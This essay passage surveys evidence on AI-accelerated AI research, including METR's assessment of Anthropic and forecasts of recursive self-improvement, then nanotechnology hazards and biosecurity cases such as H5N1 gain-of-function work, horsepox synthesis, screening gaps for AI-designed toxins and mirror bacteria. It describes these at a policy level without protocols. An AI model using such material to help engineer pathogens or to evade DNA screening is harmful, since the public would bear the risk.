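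A small trial gives some reason to expect the last stages to be slow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had posed the questions rejected both results. A later attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, and the judges were perhaps unusually hard to please because they had already spent a long time on the same questions.

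An automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and one accepted paper is little evidence of how often the system succeeds.

Code output suggests a stronger loop. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that AI coding tools have more than doubled the output of each researcher there. In a simple model where coding counts for half of research, eight times as much code would multiply total output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This may well be wrong, because AI tools can easily produce long-winded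 code. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

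METR's main measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models climbed this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the most recent year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as in the previous two years. The comparison includes models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026.

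Different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR's staff also considered evidence beyond the index and settled on roughly a doubling for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

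The restriction to well-specified tasks matters. Kelvin Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a computer program or a language model can grade such tasks automatically, and that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. The authors who rejected the agents' work in the trial by Kirgis and his colleagues were judging this messier kind of work. METR also gave reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

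The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute, otherwise the obvious explanation, did not cause the acceleration. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, the figure Noah Smith quotes, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, progress without AI would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for the rest of the rise to 1.9. People remained in charge, and most of the speed-up came from AI assisting them rather than working alone.

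Staff reported a much larger effect. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about twelve times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the whole acceleration came from a twelvefold increase in research effort, λ would be only about 0.26, and an explosion would require β to be even smaller. Such a low λ could mean that experiments are limiting the pace of research, or that the newest model has not yet had time to affect the index. But the self-reports are probably too high. They came partly from informal polls, and METR (2026), in reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, had already warned that its own research showed that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

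METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes passages showing that the investigators changed their view of the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information, and that they were not confident in their conclusion. Their conclusion is still evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, at least in the short term. If extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, AI assistance could hardly have sped up progress this much unless compute for experiments had also grown faster than before.

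A doubling of speed is strong evidence against the view that AI assistance has little effect on the pace of research, but it doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so that *r* is 0.7, and new tools triple research effort once. Progress immediately becomes about 2.2 times as fast. By the time software quality has doubled, progress has slowed almost to its original speed because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Someone who measured progress soon after the tools arrived would see a large acceleration, even though it was already fading.

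Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout, but whether an explosion would sustain itself depends on what would happen if that growth stopped. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how each company divides its spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, and how much additional progress each kind of spending brings. Gaining twice as many points a year on the index also does not necessarily mean that software quality is growing twice as fast, for the same reason that chess ratings can make steady progress look either linear or exponential.

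Mowshowitz reads the report much more pessimistically. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Such extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as those AI has already taken over, and the trial with the NeurIPS questions gives some reason to doubt this. His better point is that some forecasters were surprised. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the investigators were not simply confirming what they already believed.

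### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the removals included most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, including material on the bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe how far they depended on the missing evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might have disagreed.

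Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details about what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its lead and was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

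Anthropic's earlier account gives some reason to want outside checks. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was consistent with that number but misleading about how close the company was to a doubling.

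The difference matters in practice because Anthropic had set a threshold for acceleration, meant as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. If that analysis separates the effects of research labour from those of computing power, outside economists will for the first time be able to estimate *r* with data from inside a working laboratory.

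## Whether the feared hazards of nanotechnology were real

Nobody has built the self-copying machines that Joy feared, so investigators cannot measure them the way they can measure at least part of the feedback from AI that already helps with AI research. In the forty years that writers have argued about these machines, nanotechnology has raised much more ordinary health concerns.

### Drexler's assembler

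In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed a microscopic machine called an assembler. It would build objects with every atom in its intended place by holding reactive molecules in exact positions, so that they bonded only where its program required. Living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which builds a protein by joining amino acids one at a time in the order that a strand of genetic material specifies. Drexler expected assemblers to handle a much wider range of materials, including diamond.

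A single assembler would be almost useless. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would take about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. Drexler's solution was to let assemblers build more assemblers. Suppose that one floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals and copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and that each copy does the same. After ten hours, their number would have doubled thirty-six times, to about 69 billion, and together they might weigh a tenth of a milligram. They would weigh a tonne after nineteen hours and more than the Earth after about forty. Drexler added that the chemicals would run out long before then.

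The gray goo that Joy borrowed from Drexler could feed on living things instead of chemicals in a bottle, and Drexler thought it might destroy them within days. He used the name to suggest that such machines could outcompete living things and still be less interesting than crabgrass, not to describe their colour or texture. In 2004 he said he wished he had never used the term.

### Food, materials and heat

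In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Robert Freitas (2000) considered self-copying machines spreading across the Earth rather than in a bottle. He estimated that the smallest machine able to digest living matter and copy itself would need about 70 million atoms and might make a copy in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, the copies would use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours.

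Self-replicating nanomachines would have to consume living things because rock contains too little energy. Sunlight is also a poor source, since the plants and animals on a square metre of land hold about ten times as much chemical energy as the Sun delivers there in a working day. Published designs for such machines contained 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, but living matter contains only about 0.2 per cent, so copying could take up to forty-one times as long, though a careful designer might avoid that problem. Distance would also offer little protection. Machines carried on the wind from a single place would take nearly a month to spread around the world, but an attacker who released them at a million places could cut this to about forty minutes.

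Heat is the strictest limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of these machines releases about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster as it gets hotter. If the average surface temperature is to stay at or below *T*, the last doubling must take at least

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *S*)

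Here *E* is the heat released during that doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* measures how readily the surface radiates, *σ* is a physical constant and *S* is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The expression in brackets is the extra heat the planet can lose each second. Freitas starts from an average temperature of 8°C.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling, at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling, at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
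|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Self-replicating machines that consumed the biosphere quickly would release enough heat to boil or burn the organic matter they needed. Machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C would take about twenty months to consume the biosphere, and satellites could detect them during that time.

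Twenty months is probably too long. Freitas assumes that 100 megajoules are needed for every kilogram of living matter, although he estimates that only 23 per cent of that matter could become machines. If the energy is needed only for the part that becomes machines, the whole heat-limited process takes about five months. The limit also depends heavily on efficiency, as the last column shows, though Freitas knew of no design needing anywhere near as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram.

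Freitas's conclusion that people could detect every such attack early is also a little optimistic. In his example at 27°C, heat begins to slow the machines only when they weigh 50 million tonnes. If an attacker had spread them widely, they could reach that weight in under three hours. People would still have months to respond, but the defence Freitas has in mind is comparably sophisticated nanotechnology, which somebody would have to build in advance.

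His strongest reassurance was that a machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would be so complicated that it could come only from long, deliberate work, not from an accident. He thought a simpler machine that ate one uniform material, such as road asphalt or tyre rubber, was a more likely danger in the near term.

### Drexler against Smalley

All these calculations assume that someone can build an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize, disagreed. He wrote in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001) that no one would ever build Drexler's robots.

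Smalley reasoned that a chemical bond depends on the positions of all the atoms nearby. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to control perhaps five to fifteen atoms at once, with a finger for each, in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. The fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would themselves be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would often be impossible to release.

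Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*, introduced four letters between the two men. In Drexler's design, a mechanical arm brings two whole molecules together, and the atoms in each stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Molecules in a liquid meet by chance and at every angle, which allows unwanted reactions. A machine would keep them apart until it was time for them to react, then hold them at the best angle while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second.

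Smalley then made a better objection. He accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but noted that they do it in water and cannot make a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. He asked what chemistry would replace theirs in a dry machine. Pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires all the atoms involved to move along a particular path. An enzyme guides them along that path by surrounding them. Smalley suspected that very few reactions would work reliably by pushing alone.

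The fingers objection fails. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that many reactions involve only two reactants, that experimenters had already joined two with a single microscope tip, and that a ribosome makes precise proteins without gripping individual atoms. In the year of the letters, a Japanese team used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, which shows that atoms do not always stick to the tool.

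Drexler had no comparable answer on the range of reactions. He referred Smalley to the calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), but calculations could not show that a long list of reactions would work in practice. Nor could biology. One speaker in a University of Nottingham debate, which the physicist Philip Moriarty helped to publish, called living cells a "tremendous existence proof" of complex machines on this scale, then asked whether they prove Drexler's version feasible. They do not, because a cell's soft machines depend on water and constant jostling, while a machine made of diamond gears would have to work despite the jostling.

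In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question and supported neither Drexler nor Smalley. It found that nobody could reliably predict an assembler's range of reactions, error rates or speed, and it recommended experiments. This seems right given the evidence at the time. Smalley had shown that Drexler's optimism was unproven, but to prove an assembler impossible he would have had to rule out every design.

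Freitas and Merkle were less cautious and suggested the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019. They noted that forty-five years separated the first self-copying toy blocks, which a person had to shake, from a self-copying Lego robot in 2002. They then added that interval to the dates when biologists first put together a living amoeba from the parts of others. One interval from a different kind of machine is very weak evidence, and the dates have passed without an assembler. However, they also said the schedule depended more on funding than on technical difficulty, which makes the forecast hard to refute.

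### Factories that cannot forage

Drexler changed his proposal more than his critics usually acknowledge. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful manufacturing requires no free-living replicators. A desktop factory could contain many small devices, each fixed in place and doing one job, with conveyors carrying parts between them. It would need purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. Such a factory could build a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but neither factory could move around on its own or use plants as raw material.

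A free-living replicator would need parts that a factory doesn't, including those for finding food, breaking it down and moving about. These extra parts would make it slower and harder to design, so a manufacturer would have no reason to want one. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that gray goo is very unlikely to result from an industrial accident.

The argument does not cover someone who builds such a machine on purpose. Its proponents accepted that physics permits this, but considered weapons made by advanced manufacturing a more urgent danger. A factory that could produce another factory within hours could also produce missiles or drones very quickly, without any self-copying dust.

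### Atomically precise manufacturing in 2025 and 2026

Drexler now calls his goal atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, recorded his explanation that "nanotechnology" often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and small devices. The field he meant still had no working factory by the time of Freitas and Merkle's forecast.

Building with mechanically positioned atoms and molecules has since had some experimental success. In 2025, researchers at the company CBN Nano Technologies used mechanical positioning to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from the tip of a microscope. In 2026 they reported adding material too. At about −269°C, they moved molecules that each carried a pair of carbon atoms to chosen sites on a silicon surface, and the pair transferred in 184 of 197 attempts. By repeating the process, they built chains of four carbon atoms.

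These results contradict the strongest version of Smalley's claim, because the researchers made precise bonds without an enzyme or water. The molecules released their carbon by breaking a bond to germanium, an element that Freitas and Merkle had proposed for such tools. But the list of reactions is still short, as Smalley expected, and the work is still very far from an assembler. At a success rate of 93 per cent, the chance of making a hundred placements without a failure is about one in 900. Freitas's smallest replicator would need around 35 million placements of two atoms each. For an even chance of a perfect copy, no more than about one placement in 50 million could fail. A machine that could find and repair its mistakes could tolerate more failures, but nobody has built one.

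### The harms that did appear

While Drexler and Smalley argued, companies were already selling products that contained very small particles and fibres. A material can behave differently in this form, partly because it has far more surface. Cutting a one-centimetre cube into cubes ten nanometres wide raises the total surface area from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres.

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the risks of nanotechnology. Their working group reported in July 2004 that most nanotechnologies posed no new dangers, because the particles were fixed inside a product. It was more worried about loose particles and nanotubes, which people might inhale. It recommended that regulators treat a chemical in the form of nanoparticles as a new substance, and that companies avoid releasing such particles into the environment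 until more was known. The group thought self-replicating machines were too remote a prospect to concern regulators.

*Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, describes the safety of nanomaterials as the only nanotechnology policy issue on which a broad consensus was forming. Environmental groups feared pollution, while companies feared that unfounded alarm would make the public reject their products, as Europeans had rejected genetically modified crops.

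Carbon nanotubes soon became a specific concern. Asbestos is dangerous partly because its fibres are too long for the immune system's scavenger cells to swallow. The cells' repeated failure to swallow them causes inflammation, which can eventually lead to cancer in the lining around the lungs. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, or asbestos into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles the one around the lungs. Within a week, the long nanotubes had caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibres, while the short and tangled ones had caused little of either.

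The experiment was too short to show that nanotubes cause cancer. It also could not show that inhaled nanotubes reach the lining, because the injection bypassed the lungs. Later work made the concern more serious for one type of long, stiff nanotube. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified that type as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but it did not have enough evidence to classify other nanotubes. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported lung tumours in rats that had inhaled the same type for two years. The hazard therefore depends on shape, and manufacturers can reduce it by choosing shorter fibres and keeping dust out of the air.

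The evidence on titanium dioxide is weaker. Food companies used this white pigment for decades in sweets, sauces and chewing gum, and up to half of its particles can be smaller than 100 nanometres. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. Because of this uncertainty, the EU banned it from food in 2022, with a six-month transition, but still allowed it in medicines to avoid shortages. British and Canadian officials reviewed much the same evidence and did not ban it.

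Both cases concern side effects, and neither threatens the ability or will to continue research. Losing a food colouring does not slow the design of chips or drugs. Food companies were using titanium dioxide long before anyone called it nanotechnology, so it is not a product of rapid progress.

### One machine behind the hope and the fear

The assembler matters more to the debate over a singularity because both sides have relied on it. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to protect people from engineered diseases, while Joy feared it would destroy humanity. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, both were wrong. Freitas and Merkle observe that claiming assemblers are impossible conveniently removes any worry about nanoweapons and leaves only the toxicity of particles. The claim also rules out gray goo as a possible cause of a slowdown, so a critic cannot consistently argue both that assemblers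 are impossible and that the disasters they cause will halt progress.

The same standard applies to accelerationists, who can't include the benefits of assemblers in a forecast while dismissing the dangers as science fiction. Phoenix and Drexler offer them a partial answer, since a fixed factory would provide the benefits without the risk of runaway copying, but people could still misuse it deliberately.

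Smalley thought assemblers were impossible, but he worried that fear of them would slow research. He had read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren, and nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, says that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to such dangers, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety questions were settled. Governments did not agree to one. Two days after the magazine published the letters, President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Drexler thought the belief that assemblers were impossible had held back American work on them, which would mean that scepticism delayed their development more than fear did.

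*If and Then* (2007), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, criticised arguments that start by saying a technology would have some alarming consequence if it became possible, then demand that society deal with the consequence now, as if the technology were already certain. For gray goo to happen, somebody would have to find the chemistry, build an assembler, make it free-living and get it past any defences. Even if each step had a one-in-two chance, all four together would have a chance of only one in sixteen. Nordmann argued that ethical attention is scarce, and that people who devote it to remote possibilities neglect technologies that already exist. On this view, it would have been better to study how nanotubes affect the lungs than to debate gray goo.

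The history only partly supports him. Public alarm about self-copying machines helped prompt the British study, which then directed attention to loose particles four years before Poland's experiment. A small chance of losing all life on Earth may also deserve some thought, as the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued in reply to Nordmann. It is harder to know which possibilities are remote. In 2007, software that could do much of the engineering in an AI research project would have seemed almost as speculative as an assembler.

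## Whether biological defence keeps pace with biological attack

Dangerous viruses that copy themselves already exist, so the dispute is over whether better tools for reading, writing and changing genes give more power to people who want to do harm than to people who protect others from disease.

The astronomer Martin Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, with $400 for charity at stake. Ridley (2024), in *Wuhan wager*, quotes Rees's reasoning that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Besides organised terrorists, Rees worried about loners with the mindset of people who write computer viruses.

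In the joint article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), Pinker answers that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a virus. Multiplying the number of such people by the fraction with the ability is sound, but technology can change that fraction. If Bostrom's 8,000 people would destroy civilisation given the chance, and one in 10,000 of them had the skill, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.8. If better tools raised the share to one in 100, the expected number would be 80.

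### Mousepox, bird flu and horsepox

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus more lethal. They were trying to control pest mice by making them infertile, but the modified virus killed mice that normally survive the disease, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result suggested that someone might alter a human virus to defeat a vaccine.

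The researchers said they published partly as a warning. Two other scientists in Canberra replied that specialists could have predicted the result from earlier papers. If so, the publication revealed little that was new, but the researchers had also missed a danger they could have found in the literature. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that scientists should review before starting, and the government set up an advisory board on biosecurity.

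The board faced its hardest case in 2011, after groups in the Netherlands and the United States had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Experiments that make a virus more dangerous in this way are often called gain-of-function research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, though doctors may have missed milder cases. Supporters of the experiments said the results would show which natural mutations to watch for and give people time to prepare vaccines. Critics thought this benefit was too small to justify the risk that the virus would escape or that terrorists would copy it.

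Rees and Pinker write that the experiments made the virus more virulent and more transmissible. The published papers support only the claim about transmission, because the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air survived.

In December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold details. The following month, leading influenza researchers announced a sixty-day pause in such work, which lasted a year. After reading revised versions, the board changed its mind, by twelve votes to six on the Dutch paper, and both journals published in full. The American government stopped funding similar research in 2014 and resumed it under new rules in 2017. Scientists now check samples of H5N1 from birds and cattle for mutations that experiments have linked to spread in mammals. This is a benefit of the research, though critics argue that safer experiments could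 have found many of the same mutations.

The third case was the synthesis of horsepox, an extinct virus, which a Canadian team published in 2018. The team had assembled the virus from commercially supplied DNA for about $100,000. A drug company had funded the work, hoping to produce a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper implied that someone could rebuild smallpox too, and some thought the team should not have published it. The team's leader, David Evans, argued that other scientists' synthesis of the polio virus in 2002 had already shown that such work was feasible.

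The synthesis of horsepox is weak evidence for Rees's claim about millions of capable people, because the team had spent years working with poxviruses. But it did weaken an existing defence, which is to guard the world's official smallpox stocks in two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States. This protects people much less if someone with enough skill can make the virus from its published sequence.

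### Why a vaccine is slower than a virus

The same advances have helped defenders. According to Rees and Pinker, the project that produced the first draft of the human genome had a $3 billion budget, while sequencing a person's genome now costs less than $1,000. Laboratories can therefore identify an unfamiliar virus within days. In January 2020, Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. The fastest vaccine before then, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

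Design took two days of those eleven months, and testing and manufacturing took most of the rest. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would therefore have saved less than 1 per cent of the time. Luuk's argument about slow experiments applies here almost exactly.

Chan and colleagues identify a further disadvantage for defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads without help, whereas people have to manufacture, transport and administer each dose of a vaccine. An outbreak that doubled every four days would grow from one case to a million in eighty days. Giving everyone in the world a single dose would take two hundred days at forty million doses a day, roughly the peak rate in 2021.

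Exponential growth also makes early action very valuable. In the same example, if an outbreak is noticed twenty-eight days sooner, 1,000 people are infected instead of 128,000, and health workers can trace and isolate them far more easily. Cheap sequencing may therefore protect people more by detecting outbreaks early than by speeding up vaccine design, provided that laboratories routinely test for unfamiliar viruses. Other defences, such as masks and the air filtering that Buterin wants to speed up, don't require anyone to identify the virus.

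The attacker's task is slower than the defender's until the virus is released, because a defender can study a sequence on a computer while an attacker has to produce a working virus in a laboratory. Cells die there, and experiments fail for reasons that manuals don't cover. AI's ability to help people overcome these difficulties matters more than the amount of biological information it can provide.

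### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). From June to August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for thirty-nine four-hour sessions. The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

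Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other seventy-seven could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

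So few people finished that the comparison is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also tracked twenty-two intermediate steps, and people with AI were more likely to reach all but one of them. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose this analysis after it was clear that completion rates were low.

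Participants with AI increasingly doubted that it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order correctly, because the models often recommended the wrong materials.

A failure rate of about 94 per cent in a well-stocked laboratory is good evidence against Joy's premise that knowledge alone would be enough. But nine people finished in eight weeks with no teacher, so the need for hands-on skill may be a less secure barrier than some assume.

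In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The trial's wide interval does not rule this out either. The trial also tested only novices, and a trained biologist might make better use of the same advice. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and people have had more practice using them, so the result is a weak guide to the risk in late 2026.

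### Screening DNA orders

A novice with excellent advice would still need materials, which gives defenders another place to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Many do, but screening has been largely voluntary, and it adds costs that competitors can avoid by not screening.

In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from thirty-eight companies, with the FBI's approval. Thirty-six companies supplied them, which showed how uneven the checks were. The pieces were harmless by themselves, but the companies should have asked more questions.

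AI design tools can propose proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software missed many such designs, which existed only on a computer. They worked with the software's suppliers on an update, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

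Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses holds up well here, because the threat and the defence are both software and suppliers can send an update to every customer at once. Chan and colleagues similarly expect attack and defence to keep pace more easily in largely digital fields. But an update doesn't protect against orders placed with companies that don't screen. The remaining 3 per cent also matters, because even one missed sequence could be dangerous.

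### The warning about mirror bacteria

Vaccines, antibiotics and screening are designed for threats that resemble natural ones, and a mirror bacterium might resist most of these defences. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built completely from the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make reversed molecules for medicine because the body breaks them down slowly.

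In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for a broad discussion of the danger. Its thirty-eight authors came from ten countries, and several had previously hoped to build mirror cells. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports that Kate Adamala had helped to lead a large American research project on them.

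The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by researchers in Singapore, explains that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium because they recognise molecules largely by shape. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail against it. Chemists could probably make mirror-image antibiotics, but antibiotics work much less well without help from the immune system.

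The danger is an extrapolation from known biology, and some scientists doubt it. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and not survive well. They would find fewer usable nutrients, which may limit how far they spread, but that does not show that they would be harmless to a person who inhaled them.

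The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records an American workshop held in September 2025, shows that the science remains unsettled. Participants disagreed about how the immune system would react, and one said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. Researchers can test mirror molecules in animals, but confirming the worst fears would require making the organism. Ellington, despite his doubts, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could lead to cells that copy themselves.

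Scientists have not agreed on where research should stop. The Singapore researchers favour closer scrutiny as work approaches a living cell, so that chemists can keep making useful mirror molecules. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research organisation RAND, are more doubtful about adjusting the rules as research proceeds. They argue that there are few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to reach an understanding with China early, and to promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so.

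Official bodies have mostly accepted the warning. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks "extraordinarily high", though it said most experts thought mirror organisms were at least a decade away. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but no binding global ban exists.

So far the restraint has held. Mint attributes this to five conditions, including a small research community, no commercial investment and no government whose standing depended on being first. A simpler reason is that nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium, so keeping the promise has required researchers to give up almost nothing. Their restraint will be tested when the work gets easier. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled an artificial cell from ordinary, non-mirror molecules that could copy its genome and divide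 for a few generations. Amodei has argued that an AI model more capable than today's could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

Mirror life is close to what Bostrom called a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Scientists may have recognised its danger before anyone created it. Their warning could also help attackers, but Kalra and her colleagues consider secrecy impractical because the materials and skills are already spread around the world.

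### What the United States now forbids

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, covers all of these cases. It denies federal funding to research that could have serious consequences for society by making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it defeat a vaccine, or bringing back an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson reads the policy as forbidding the kind of experiment done on H5N1 and observes that most of its seven categories appeared in the Fink committee's report twenty-two years earlier.

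Scientists need a recommendation from an independent review body for work that might produce a more dangerous agent. The body should normally decide within ninety days. Anyone who produces such an agent unexpectedly must stop at once and report it within twenty-four hours. Failure to recognise and report it can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

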